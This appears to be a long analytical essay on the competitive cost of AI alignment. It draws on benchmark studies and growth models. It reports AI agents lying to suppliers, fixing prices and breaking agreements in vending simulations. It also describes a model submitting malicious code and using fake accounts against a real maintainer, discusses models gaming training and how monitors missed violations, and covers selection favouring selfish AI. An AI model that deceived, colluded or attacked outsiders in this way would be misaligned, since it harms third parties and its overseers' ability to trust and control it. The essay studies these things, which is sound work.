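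Most of these examples don't make the tax negative, because Birch can use them too. Better mathematics helps a freight company whatever its profits are spent on. A technique that improves both AI systems equally doesn't change the tax, which is the difference between them. The tax is negative only if alignment gives Alder something that Birch can't get without being aligned.

Trust is the best candidate. Shippers might pay more for a carrier whose AI never inflates a bill or hides a damaged container. But they have to be able to tell the two companies apart, and Birch's AI may profit from deceiving them.

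Customers' choices only partly support the argument. Leike reported that most of OpenAI's customers preferred InstructGPT to unaligned models of similar size. In one comparison, people preferred a version of InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. But more people went on to use the image generators Stable Diffusion and Midjourney than OpenAI's DALL·E 2, which was released with stricter safeguards. Leike cautioned that the products differed in other ways. He also worked for OpenAI, and both cases are several years old.

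The two cases involve different parts of alignment. InstructGPT was trained to help its users, whereas an unaligned language model of the time would often continue their text instead. DALL·E 2's safeguards stopped some users from doing what they wanted, even when it was legitimate. Customers will probably pay for an AI trained to help them, but not for one that restricts them to protect someone else. Alder's spending on helpfulness could therefore pay for itself, while safeguards that protect other people would remain an expense.

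The clean-energy essay concedes that its techniques are very unlikely to be enough for superintelligent systems, and that more capable models may find new ways around oversight. One reader objected that the whole argument depends on nobody building an unaligned superintelligence soon. Another worried that companies would relabel ordinary product development as safety work to collect the subsidies, a risk that is hard to avoid when the same technique serves both.

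### The unaligned system's own alignment problem

Birch also has to spend effort on alignment. If Birch's AI wants paperclips, it gains nothing from building a smarter AI that wants something else. The same problem appears in a passage from *AI 2027*, a scenario about the near future of AI, which *Alignment Pretraining* uses for one of its test questions. In it, a system called Agent-4 has to design its successor, Agent-5, and faces the question of "how to make Agent-5 aligned to Agent-4".

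Birch's unaligned AI can do the research needed to control its successor, delay building one, or risk building one it can't control. Each option puts Birch at a disadvantage that a simple comparison between an aligned and an unaligned model leaves out. Suppose that keeping each new generation of AI on the right goals takes 12 per cent of Alder's budget and 8 per cent of Birch's. Alder's disadvantage is then 4 percentage points, not 12.

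If nobody can solve the problem, Birch's AI may lose control of the company to its successor. But Alder would still face an unaligned competitor, probably a more capable one.

Alignment could also take much less work for Birch than for Alder. Carlsmith mentions the common view that goodness is harder to measure than something like clicks, and so harder to aim an AI at. Paperclips are also easy to count, although a successor could still learn to cheat the count. Birch's AI is also a more capable supervisor than a person. Alder's AI can help supervise its successor too, but the shareholders then have to trust its judgement.

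Carlsmith also points out that AIs with some value systems may not care whether those values last. Such an AI can build the most capable successor available without putting any effort into controlling the successor's goals. An AI that cares only about its current task, or about growth of any kind, might fit this description, though a typical paperclip maximiser would not, because it has strong reason to care about its successor's goals. Such an AI's original goals could disappear within a few generations while the company it runs keeps gaining on Alder.

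People could avoid some of this cost by caring less themselves. Christiano does so about later human generations, but is much less willing to do so about AI. Shareholders who became as indifferent as their rival would save money but might lose the company.

### What short benchmarks leave out

A one-point loss on a short test doesn't determine how much worse a system will do on long tasks. Suppose that Alder's AI gets each step of a task right 98 per cent of the time and Birch's 99 per cent, and that a single mistake ruins the task. If mistakes are independent, Alder's AI will finish about 13 per cent of 100-step tasks and Birch's about 37 per cent. If both systems can notice and repair their mistakes, the gap may be much smaller.

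The measurements also depend on somebody knowing the right answers. Huang and colleagues measured reasoning with exam questions and harm with an automatic moderator. Once an AI works on problems whose answers its overseers can't judge, they may not be able to tell how well it performs or whether it is aligned. Leike expected existing alignment methods to stop working at about this point, because people would need help from AI to evaluate the results. The cost of aligning InstructGPT is therefore a poor guide to the cost of aligning such a system.

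A capable model might also recognise that it is in training and behave well to protect goals that its developers would otherwise change. Tice and colleagues acknowledge that their models were too weak for this deception, so their figures don't include the tax from preventing it. *EvalSafetyGap* discusses a related hypothesis, that some safety training changes a model's refusals more readily than its underlying knowledge and reasoning. If this is right, some methods may have a low tax because they change so little. Alder could then accept a tax of one or two points and still not have an aligned AI, and nobody would know how large the tax for an aligned one would be.

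## What AI agents do when they compete

Benchmarks of the alignment tax test each model by itself. Once Alder's AI has rivals, moral constraints such as its shareholders' refusal to bribe can also lose it business, because Birch's AI has more options. A real company can't rely on winning despite such constraints, though Carlsmith notes that heroes in fiction often do. He also mentions a less obvious disadvantage. Some agents carry out a harmful plan because they never consider whether it would hurt anyone, while a more reflective competitor holds back. They might reject the plan too if they considered the harm.

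For a single decision, the cost of a constraint is easy to state. Let *A* be all the actions open to a company, *H* the honest ones among them, and *π*(*a*) the profit from action *a*. Then

max *π*(*a*) over *H* ≤ max *π*(*a*) over *A*.

The two sides are equal whenever the most profitable action is honest, so the constraint doesn't reduce profit in those cases. The inequality also assumes that everyone else's behaviour stays the same, although other people may treat a company better once they know it won't cheat. Suppose an honest buyer earns $3 on an order, while a buyer who keeps the goods and never pays makes $5. Cheating pays better if there is only one order. But if suppliers stop dealing with cheats, the honest buyer is ahead after the second order, with $6 to the cheat's $5. An experiment in which nobody can check a claim or remember a broken promise will therefore tend to overstate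 the advantage of cheating.

It is also hard to tell whether an agent that cheated succeeded because it cheated. The cleanest test would be to have two copies of the same model compete, with only one forbidden to lie. Most experiments instead compare a model before and after training, or models from different companies, which differ in skill as well as in willingness to cheat.

Researchers first studied the trade-off in games. The MACHIAVELLI benchmark, released by Pan and colleagues in 2023, contains 134 text adventures labeled for deception, harm and power-seeking. Agents trained only to score points tended to behave worse, and prompts about ethics made language models behave better but score fewer points. However, the agents had no rivals, and the story writers had decided in advance which choices would earn points.

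### Winning customers and votes

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, made models compete for an audience. Two small open-weight models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, wrote sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates and social media posts about real news stories. A model wrote two versions of each message, and 20 people simulated by GPT-4o mini chose between them. The model then trained on the version most of them preferred. In a variant with text feedback, it also learned to predict what the audience would say about both versions. GPT-4o checked messages written before and after training for misconduct.

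The table gives the results with text feedback. A model that gained nothing from training would win 50 per cent of contests against its untrained self.

| Arena | Model | Contests won | False or misleading messages, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% → 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% → 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% → 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% → 6.4% |
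| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% → 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% → 5.5% |

Campaign statements also became more populist, with Qwen's rate rising from 26.7 to 29.9 per cent. Both models' posts encouraged unsafe behaviour slightly more often. All this happened even though the models had instructions to stay truthful.

El and Zou's headline figures make the trade-off between performance and honesty look neater than it was, because they pair results from different training methods and different models. The 6.3 per cent gain in sales came from training without text feedback, where deceptive marketing rose by only 5.7 per cent. The 14 per cent rise in deceptive marketing that they set beside it came from training with text feedback. For elections, they set Llama's gain in votes beside Qwen's rise in disinformation. Misconduct still rose in nine of the ten comparisons they made,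 so the general pattern holds.

Whether the misconduct won the contests is much less clear. Llama's misleading sales pitches increased by about three in every thousand. Even if each of those won a sale Llama would otherwise have lost, they would account for about 0.3 of the 5.9 points it gained. Qwen's pitches became more misleading but sold hardly any better, and Llama's posts became more popular as their false claims declined. Most of the advantage probably came from more appealing writing, or from exaggeration too mild for the checker to count. For example, one trained model praised a watch case's "high-quality materials", which were not mentioned in its description.

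If so, Alder could train its AI on customers' choices, discard every pitch that a checker flags, and keep most of the gain. El and Zou didn't test this. Their simulated buyers also couldn't punish a lie, because they chose once between two messages and never received the product. Real people preferred the trained Llama's pitches in 56.2 per cent of 925 comparisons, which suggests that the simulated buyers were realistic, but the real people never received the product either.

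### A year of selling snacks

Lies have more time to backfire in simulations by Andon Labs, a San Francisco company that tests AI agents. In its *Vending-Bench 2*, a model starts with $500 and runs a vending machine for a simulated year. The model finds suppliers, bargains by email, sets prices and answers complaints. Its score is the money in the bank at the end. Some deliveries never arrive, and Epoch AI notes that some suppliers try to exploit the model. In a competitive version, Vending-Bench Arena, several models run machines at the same location and can email, trade with and pay one another.

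Andon Labs reported in *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (September 2026) that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had the highest solo average, $15,515, followed by OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol with $14,428. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had averaged $11,182, but its successor, Opus 5.5, earned $9,235.

In April 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 beat Claude Opus 4.7 in the Arena contest that came closest to matching a scrupulous agent against a ruthless one. Opus 4.7 lied to suppliers and denied customers refunds, while GPT-5.5 used clean tactics, according to Blockchain.News' *GPT‑5.5 Beats Claude Opus 4.7 in Andon Labs' Vending‑Bench Arena* (2026). That report relies on OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, who was praising his own product, but Distill Intelligence's summary of Andon Labs' work gives the same account and adds that misconduct did not bring better outcomes. The contest shows that an honest agent can win,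 but it doesn't rule out that honesty put GPT-5.5 at a disadvantage, because the two models also differed in skill.

A month later, Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found that Opus 4.8 lacked most of its predecessors' deception and power-seeking and earned less than they did, which seemed to conflict with the earlier evidence. But Opus 4.8 also did worse on Blueprint-Bench 2, in which models draw floor plans from photographs of apartments. Deception doesn't help with that task, so at least part of the decline in performance must have had another cause.

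The models also agreed to fix prices in a July contest, where each bought drinks at $1.50 a bottle. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum selling price of $2.15, the others agreed, and Sol immediately cut its own price to $2.14. Opus 5's water sales fell to zero overnight. When it matched the lower price, Sol demanded that the simulation's management penalise Opus 5 for breaking the agreement. The management acknowledged such complaints but never intervened, according to *Клод Опус 5 став "безжальним", керуючи торговельним автоматом* (Сизов, 2026).

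Undercutting cost Sol one cent of a 65-cent margin. If the three machines had been sharing customers equally, taking every customer would have nearly tripled Sol's profit until the others responded. The customers came for the lower price, and the false promise helped only by keeping the rivals at $2.15. A seller that had openly refused to join the cartel could also have charged $2.14. Alder may therefore lose little by staying out of a cartel among its competitors, because it can still undercut them. It would lose more by giving up a share in a cartel that lasted.

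Sol finished that contest with about $7,400, Opus 5 with about $7,000 and Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, with about $3,200, according to TechFeed. *AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation* (2026) reports that Opus 5 broke 11 agreements, far more than its rivals. The article mistakenly names Opus 5 as the winner because it confuses the model's solo score with the Arena result. If the count is right, Opus 5 broke the most agreements and finished a close second to Sol, which had also cheated.

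By September the price-fixing had stopped. Andon Labs found no collusion among GPT-6 Sol, Opus 5.5 and xAI's Grok 4.7, but all three still deceived suppliers. GPT-6 Sol kept goods it hadn't paid for, which presumably added to its balance. Opus 5.5 invented price histories to bargain with, and Grok 4.7 had a written policy of hiding duplicate shipments. GPT-6 Sol won three of four Arena games and averaged $10,530, ahead of Opus 5.5 with $8,094 and Grok 4.7 with $7,930. Since all three cheated, cheating alone can't explain why GPT-6 Sol won, though it may have cheated more profitably.

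Ordinary business skill probably matters more than dishonesty at present. Epoch AI cites an Andon Labs estimate that a good human strategy could earn about $63,000 in the solo version, four times what GPT-6 Astra made. Real markets have been harder. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, AI agents invent businesses and compete for actual profit, and eight of their ventures had lost between $18 and $503 each. When competitors leave so much money unearned, a small advantage in skill can easily earn more than a few lies would. Dishonesty could matter more as models approach the limit of what honest trading can earn.

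These agents were not clearly unaligned in the narrow sense of failing to do what their owner wanted. Their task was to make money, and the simulation scored nothing else. An owner who cares only about profit might be content with an AI that cheats suppliers. Alder's shareholders, who want to trade honestly, would have to rely on the model to follow a rule that interferes with its task, and a model's stated principles are a poor guide to whether it will. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that Claude Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs of the company's other business simulations. Anthropic acknowledges that, in a business evaluation, Fable 5 rationalised fixing prices after describing the practice as unethical.

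### How well restraint holds under pressure

A difficult task can put a model under pressure even without a rival. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a cybersecurity exercise in a simulated network. AISI had deliberately left internet access on, and the usual safeguards against cyberattacks were off. In 9 of 43 runs, Mythos 5 went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst run, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and set up fake accounts to press the project's maintainer into accepting it. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) notes that the attempt caused no real-world harm.

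Mythos 5 had described the maintainer as part of the simulation, so it might not have realised that the maintainer was a real person. To test this, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues replayed the episode in a fully simulated environment (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). The model resumed its task from a summary of earlier work, to which they added evidence that the maintainer was real and had no part in the exercise. With about four pieces of evidence added, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked separately, that an attack would harm a real person. It still attacked in every run, even with 16 pieces. When the summary also told it explicitly not to attack, it did so in 3 of 25 runs.

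Six of the seven models in this experiment often attacked in situations where, when asked, they said an attack would hurt real people. Depending on the model, only 11 to 57 per cent of the runs with an attack contained any written reasoning about harm. Many of these agents behaved like the unreflective competitor that Carlsmith describes, who never reaches the point of rejecting the plan. When Mythos 5 considered who the maintainer was, it often reasoned badly. For instance, it treated a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as evidence that the maintainer was an AI, though human programmers use such assistants too. Every clearly invalid argument that Järviniemi and colleagues identified supported the conclusion that let the model continue.

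They then ran eight models through 100 varied scenarios, again simulated, to measure how often each would try to deliver an attack on an outsider. Mythos 5 tried to in 60 per cent of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32 per cent, Opus 4.8 in 8 per cent, GPT-5.6 Sol in 7 per cent, and the other four in 1 per cent or less. GPT-6 Astra's figure is hard to interpret because in 89 per cent of its runs it wrote that the results were fabricated.

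GPT-5.5 won the April Arena contest cleanly and never delivered an attack. But the reasons it wrote for stopping were mostly practical obstacles, as were those of Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5, whereas Opus 5 mostly reasoned that an attack would be harmful or outside its task. Some good conduct may therefore depend on cheating being difficult and could disappear as models become more capable.

The low rates of misbehaviour in Anthropic's newer models vary a good deal with the test. Before it assessed the AISI case, Anthropic investigated four incidents in which its models had broken into real systems during exercises. It built a simulated exercise that could not be solved without going out of bounds, and Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in it about 80 per cent of the time. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 misbehaved about 30 per cent of the time across Anthropic's replications, compared with 1 and 0.3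 per cent in AISI's scenarios. The tests measured somewhat different things, but Alder would be unwise to treat the lower figures as guaranteed.

XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about why the newer models did better. One explanation is better training. Anthropic found that adding more alignment exercises to training reduced biased reasoning on a test the model had not been trained on. The other explanation is that the newer models more often recognise when their alignment is being tested. Mythos 5 raised the possibility that it was being tested in only 2 per cent of AISI's runs, and its successors did so much more often. Järviniemi and colleagues conclude that they can't confidently attribute the improvement to alignment. Anthropic's experiment is direct evidence for the first explanation,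 but it covers only one of the faults involved, and both explanations could be partly right.

Nothing in these incidents suggests that the models had a purpose of their own, as Birch's system does. In the first four incidents it investigated, Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task, no coordination between agents and no attempt to avoid oversight. The models behaved more like employees who will do almost anything to finish a job. AISI's evidence comes only from cybersecurity exercises, but *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes leading models that sabotaged code and assisted fraud in other kinds of work. Case studies can't show how common such conduct is, but these do show that Alder can't yet assume its AI will keep to the shareholders' rules when a rule prevents it from getting a result.

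Supervision would catch some of the violations. Anthropic reports that its newer monitors, which block dangerous actions as they happen, reliably caught the behaviour in the company's own incidents. A monitor that read the model's reasoning afterwards would have missed the incident involving Mythos 5 because, like the model, it accepted the argument that everything was simulated.

If an AI behaves well partly because it suspects a test, that suspicion may also make it less competitive. The Chinese outlet 新智元 reports in *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026) that Claude Fable 5.2 recognised Vending-Bench 2 and recalled details from the paper about it. It suspected that its trading partners were fake and treated a supplier's bankruptcy as a trap. It also placed orders too small for wholesale prices, bargained weakly and finished twelfth. The suspicion may not have caused the timid trading, but an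 AI that treated Alder's real suppliers this way would lose business without making the company more honest.

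## How small disadvantages compound

An AI that bargains weakly or refuses to pay bribes loses a little business at a time. Whether Alder can stay competitive despite these losses depends less on the size of each one than on whether they slow the company's growth. If Alder keeps growing even slightly more slowly than Birch, Birch will eventually overtake it, however large Alder's lead.

### One-off losses and slower growth

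Suppose that people with aligned AI hold 99 times as much as an unaligned bloc, as in Christiano's example, and that both blocs keep the same values throughout. Call this starting ratio *R*₀. Alignment costs people a fraction *c* of their resources once, and it also makes their growth rate lower than the rival's by a fraction *t*. Once the rival has doubled its resources *n* times, the ratio is

*R* = *R*₀(1 − *c*) × 2^(−*tn*).

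If people hold 99 times as many resources as a rival bloc and lose 10 per cent of them once, the ratio falls to about 89:1. Their share of the total falls from 99 to 98.9 per cent and stays there. With slower growth, the disadvantage keeps increasing. If people's resources grow 10 per cent more slowly, they double nine times while the rival's double ten times, which halves people's lead. The two blocs are level after the rival's resources have doubled about 66 times.

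A larger lead helps little. Starting at 999:1 would only delay parity to about 100 doublings, while halving *t* would delay it to 133.

The formula counts doublings because the ratio depends on how much the economy has grown, regardless of how long that took. An economy growing at 3 per cent a year doubles about every 23 years, so 66 doublings would take more than 1,500 years. If AI sped up growth, a handicap that seems harmless at today's pace could decide the outcome within a lifetime. Parity would come in 66 years if the economy doubled every year, and in five and a half years if it doubled every month.

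Growth may also end before the blocs reach parity. Humanity uses energy at a rate of about 20 terawatts, and the Sun gives off about 19 trillion times as much, so energy use can double only 44 times before reaching the Sun's total output. The table assumes that each bloc's influence is proportional to its energy use.

| How much more slowly people grow | Rival's doublings until parity | People's share when the blocs use all the Sun's output |
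|---|---|---|
| 1% | 663 | 98.6% |
| 5% | 133 | 95% |
| 10% | 66 | 77% |
| 20% | 33 | 8% |
| 30% | 22 | 0.3% |

These figures are rough, because both blocs could keep growing by using energy more efficiently or by leaving the solar system. But the figures show how sharply the outcome can depend on *t*. People keep nearly everything when *t* is 5 per cent and lose nearly everything when it is 20 per cent.

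### Which costs slow growth

Developing an alignment method that works for every later system sets Alder back only once. A single delay also sets it back once, but the size of the setback depends on the pace of growth. A 100-day delay reduces Alder's resources by less than 1 per cent if they double every 23 years, about 17 per cent if every year, and 90 per cent if every month. If every new generation of AI needs its own delay, Alder grows more slowly for as long as new generations keep coming.

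A small rise in running costs can slow growth by a larger percentage. Suppose Alder earns $100 million a year, spends $80 million and reinvests the other $20 million. If alignment raises its spending by 5 per cent, to $84 million, it has only $16 million to reinvest and grows a fifth more slowly. Even an alignment tax that looks low on a benchmark could therefore be serious for a company with thin margins. If the $4 million came instead from money the shareholders would have spent on themselves, growth wouldn't change.

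Diminishing returns would limit the damage. If each new ship earns less than the last, both companies eventually stop growing. Alder's higher costs leave it with a smaller fleet, but its share does not keep shrinking. Standard economic models often have diminishing returns because machines become less useful when there are too few workers to run them. AI that replaces workers weakens this limit, since a company can then add labour as easily as it adds ships.

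Alder can also recover if its handicap fades. Suppose *t* starts at 10 per cent and halves with every ten doublings. Alder's lead then shrinks only from 99:1 to about 36:1 over the whole future. This is one reason for Christiano's requirement that the overhead of alignment approach zero as a share of the total.

Transfers between the blocs matter too, especially when one is very small. Christiano worries that some people will hand resources to an unaligned AI because it seems like a good idea at the time. If people gave away 1 per cent of what they had, a rival that started with 1 per cent of the world's resources would roughly double its share, and the ratio of aligned to unaligned resources would fall from 99:1 to about 49:1.

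### Spending and saving

People can also lose influence over the future by spending their resources on present enjoyment. Christiano imagines an unaligned AI that has 1 per cent of the world's resources and devotes all of it to influencing the future. People have the other 99 per cent but devote only a tenth of it, or 9.9 per cent of the world's resources, to the same purpose. The AI therefore accounts for 1 part in 10.9 of the total effort, which gives it about 9 per cent of the influence.

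Christiano considers this a one-time advantage. In his simplest approximation, only people's preferences about the long run count, so someone who cares less about the future starts with a smaller stake in it, but that stake can then grow as fast as the AI's. He adds that a majority might recover even the initial loss by taxing savers. He also expects most of people's short-term wishes to be compatible with defending themselves and gathering resources, though he isn't confident of this.

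The AI's advantage is a one-time gain only if people don't spend the invested tenth. If the next generation spends nine tenths of what it inherits, the ratio falls from 9.9 to 0.99, which puts the AI slightly ahead. Dai raised the related problem that people's preferences may be inconsistent over time. For example, a shareholder may sincerely plan to start saving next year, and still have the same plan a year later. If people keep reinvesting only a tenth of their income while the AI reinvests all of its income, *t* is 0.9 and a 99:1 lead disappears after about seven doublings.

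Taxing savers could prevent this, but the government would have to take about nine tenths of the AI's investment income to bring its growth down to that of people who reinvest a tenth of their income. A general tax on saving would also hit Alder, which is trying to grow on people's behalf. And people would have to introduce the tax while they still had the power to collect it from Birch.

Dai thought Christiano's reply was "too glib" for another reason. People might, on reflection, wish they had given the long run much more weight. If so, their present spending doesn't show how much of the future they really want, and even a one-time loss could deprive them of much of what the universe could have offered. Dai also doubted that the AI's advantage would occur only once. Christiano answered that he also worried about people not understanding or caring about the long-term future, and about AI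 giving them new opportunities to ruin it.

### When savers come to own everything

Economists have studied a similar question about which traders survive in a market over the long run. *If You're So Smart, Why Aren't You Rich?* (Blume and Easley, 2006) assumes that traders can buy insurance against every possible event and borrow against all their future income, and that the economy's total resources stay within fixed limits. In this model, if everyone forecasts equally well, every trader's share shrinks towards zero except those of the most patient.

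A bloc that spends less of its wealth can take centuries to catch up. Suppose people spend 4 per cent of their wealth each year and Birch's bloc spends 3 per cent, and both earn the same return on the rest. The ratio of people's wealth to the bloc's then shrinks by a factor of 0.96/0.97 each year, so a 99:1 lead takes about 443 years to disappear. Faster growth doesn't bring parity any sooner here, because the ratio changes only through the difference in the fixed shares they spend each year.

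Good forecasts can make up for impatience. In the simplest version of the model, a trader's long-run success depends on

ln *β* − Σ *p* ln(*p*/*q*).

Here *β* is the share of wealth that the trader keeps each year, *p* is the true probability of each event, *q* is the probability the trader assigns to it, and the sum covers all possible events. The trader with the highest score eventually holds nearly all the wealth.

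Suppose a canal stays open in 80 per cent of years but Birch believes the figure is 70 per cent. Its mistaken bets cost it about 2.6 per cent a year relative to a trader with the correct figure. That is more than the 1 per cent or so a year that Birch gains by saving more, so the less thrifty people end up richer if they forecast correctly. An aligned AI that followed its shareholders' mistaken forecasts would suffer the same loss as Birch.

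The conclusion is weaker when markets are less complete. Blume and Easley showed that a trader with mistaken beliefs can then outlast a better forecaster, for example if the mistakes lead it to save more. People who don't save much could also keep a share of the economy if they had an income they couldn't sell or borrow against. For instance, the income from a permanent right to 5 per cent of all port fees would grow in step with the fees, but impatient owners would eventually sell the right if they could.

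The theorem assumes that owners can keep what they own, so it doesn't cover theft, war, or redistribution by majority vote. It also assumes that each trader's willingness to save stays the same, which may not be true of AI systems that copy and modify themselves.

### Waiting for people

Saving matters less if Alder can't use its money as quickly as Birch. Suppose that a fraction *h* of the time a job used to take still has to pass at human speed, because a person reads, thinks and approves, while AI does the rest *s* times faster. The whole job then speeds up by a factor of

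1 / [*h* + (1 − *h*)/*s*].

However fast the AI becomes, this can never exceed 1/*h*. The rule is known in computing as Amdahl's law.

If human review takes up 5 per cent of the original time and the AI is ten times as fast as people, Alder works 6.9 times as fast as before, compared with ten times for a rival that skips review. If the AI is a thousand times as fast, Alder works 19.6 times as fast and its rival a thousand. Alder's speed relative to its rival falls from 69 per cent to 2 per cent, although its shareholders spend no more time on each job than before. The loss from human review therefore grows as AI gets faster, unlike *t* in the growth formula, which is fixed.

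Birch has to wait for some things too, such as customers, courts and weather. If these delays take up 20 per cent of the original time for both companies, Birch can never work at more than five times its original speed, and Alder, which needs an extra 5 per cent for review, can never work at more than four times. Shared delays narrow the gap considerably. But if growth is proportional to working speed, Alder still grows 20 per cent more slowly, and in the table above a gap of that size would be enough for people to lose most of their influence.

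The best place to look for this bottleneck is at AI developers, because they use AI to build better AI. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and development, and noted that people remained involved as AI took over some of the work. About 88 per cent of code changes at Google DeepMind still needed a person to steer or contribute, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (October 2026).

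The 88 per cent figure counts code changes, whereas *h* measures time, so it doesn't show that *h* is 88 per cent. If each of those changes needed a person for its whole duration, the greatest possible speed-up would be about 1.14. If each needed a person for only a tenth of its duration, the limit would be about 11. People also may not have caused the lack of acceleration, since a shortage of computing power could have the same effect.

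Other evidence suggests that people are not holding research back much so far. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) describes an interview published in late November in which the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement, where AI helps build its successors, a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) discusses a study of Anthropic by the evaluation organisation METR, which estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast (range 1.3 to 3 times) as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI's work on research and found no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration.

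However, a doubling of speed is too small to show how much review can limit an AI system. If review takes 5 per cent of the original time, the AI has to do the rest 2.1 times as fast, instead of twice as fast, to double the overall speed. A twentyfold speed-up would be impossible, because the review alone would take up all the available time.

People may not need to review the work. If human values direct AI labour, as Carlsmith imagines, people only have to choose its goals. Alder's shareholders could spend ten years discussing what the company's wealth is for without delaying any of its ships.

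This answers the objection about speed if the AI can be trusted to choose the means. At present it often can't be, as the agents that fixed prices and attacked outsiders have shown. Means and ends are also sometimes hard to separate. For example, the most profitable port might displace a town the shareholders care about.

A compromise would be to keep the amount of review fixed while the business grows. If the shareholders study 100 decisions a year and the AI doesn't wait for their verdicts, review never slows the business down. But when the AI goes from a thousand decisions a year to a million, the share they study falls from a tenth to one in ten thousand. They could use other AI systems to check the rest, but that would restore the coverage only if those systems were aligned too.

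### Values that want consumption itself

An AI that never waits for people may still be slower than a rival that doesn't care what it uses up. A paperclip maximiser has a reason not to waste resources, but Carlsmith's "locust" has no further use for what it gathers. He later regretted the name, which makes such agents sound like pests, and suggested "power maximizer" as a possible alternative.

Carlsmith imagines both kinds of rival settling space. When the locust-like rival reaches a new galaxy, it burns the galaxy as fast as it can to reach the next one 1 per cent sooner. Neither people nor a paperclip maximiser would want to do this, because they want the galaxy itself. But they may have to choose between burning it anyway and arriving second everywhere.

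People and a paperclip maximiser could agree to travel more slowly and share the resources they saved, but a locust-like rival would gain nothing from such a deal. Carlsmith thinks it would also gain nothing from a deal to avoid an arms race, since it would enjoy building the weapons. Setting a good example wouldn't help either, and he compares it to cooperating with a leopard.

Carlsmith's argument is strongest when the rival wants to consume immediately and expects to win. A rival that wanted to consume as much as possible in total, rather than as fast as possible, would also lose by burning a galaxy for a small gain in speed, so it might accept a slower race. Even a rival that cared only about speed might agree to a border if it expected a war to interrupt its growth.

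Physics also limits how much speed a spacecraft can gain by burning more. Nothing can travel faster than light, so extra energy adds less and less speed. Going from 99 to 99.9 per cent of the speed of light takes about three and a half times as much energy per kilogram and makes a spacecraft less than 1 per cent faster. Some of Carlsmith's acquaintances are optimistic partly for this reason. He replies that the outcome depends on details of space travel, and that he is not an expert on them.

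A future won by such agents might still have some value. They would have to be very intelligent to build spaceships and defeat rivals, and Carlsmith considers it an open question whether any mind that can reflect on itself is conscious. He is more doubtful that pleasure or kindness to the weak would survive. An audience member suggested that the winners might not need much intelligence, since something like a blight could also consume a galaxy. Carlsmith concludes that people should not simply allow unrestricted competition, because it is too likely to end very badly.

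One reply is that people could keep whatever they had already settled. A conflict is *defence-dominant* if holding something takes far fewer resources than seizing it. A commenter on Carlsmith's talk thought there was about an 80 per cent chance that conflict in space is defence-dominant in most respects, and therefore estimated that doing nothing about locust-like rivals would lose about 20 per cent of the future's expected value. The commenter still wanted precautions while the matter remained uncertain. Carlsmith is surprised that people feel so confident about space warfare, which nobody has experienced.

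Defence also protects only what somebody already holds. The same commenter warned of a race to launch space probes, which could disadvantage people who wanted to think first. Such a race would matter even more if conflict is defence-dominant, because whoever reached a star first could keep it. But the compounding would end once everything had an owner, and people who had fallen from 99 per cent to 77 could stay there.

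## Selection among AI variants

The growth calculations so far assume that each bloc's values stay fixed. But an aligned bloc consists of many AI systems, and their owners keep copying, modifying and retiring them. If owners mostly copy systems that serve people badly, people could lose control of their own bloc even if Birch wins no contracts.

Suppose Alder gives each of its 1,000 customers a separate copy of its AI. The copies learn from their own customers and gradually diverge, and ten of them start hiding minor damage to containers. Each month, Alder retires the copies that earn least and replaces them with duplicates of those that earn most. If copies that hide damage have 5 per cent more successors each month than honest copies, the ratio of dishonest to honest copies grows by 5 per cent a month. It starts at 1:99 and reaches 1:1 after 94 months, or almost eight years. If Alder replaced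 copies daily, with the same 5 per cent advantage each time, it would take about three months. This can happen even if nobody at Alder wants a dishonest AI and no honest copy becomes dishonest, because Alder selects copies only by how much they earn.

### The argument from natural selection

Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that such processes could shape AI more than its designers do. He starts from the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection. The members of a population must differ, later members must resemble earlier ones, and some kinds must spread faster than others. Alder's copies meet all three conditions. Hendrycks expects AI systems in general to meet them too, since developers reuse code, data and training methods, and companies imitate successful rivals.

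He then argues that selection tends to favour selfishness, by which he means behaviour that spreads a system's own information at the expense of others. This doesn't require a selfish motive. If one AI is easy to switch off and another is embedded in a company's daily operations, the company is more likely to keep the second. An AI whose instructions are "don't get caught breaking the law" will sometimes earn more than one that must never break it. Competition pushes companies to adopt such systems and to check them less.

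Evolution has also produced cooperation, but Hendrycks doubts that what usually causes it would protect people from AI. Animals return favours when they expect to need more of them, and a much more capable AI may need nothing from people. Animals also help relatives that share their genes, but AI systems resemble one another far more than they resemble people. Groups whose members help one another can outcompete other groups, but a group of AI systems might do better without humans in it.

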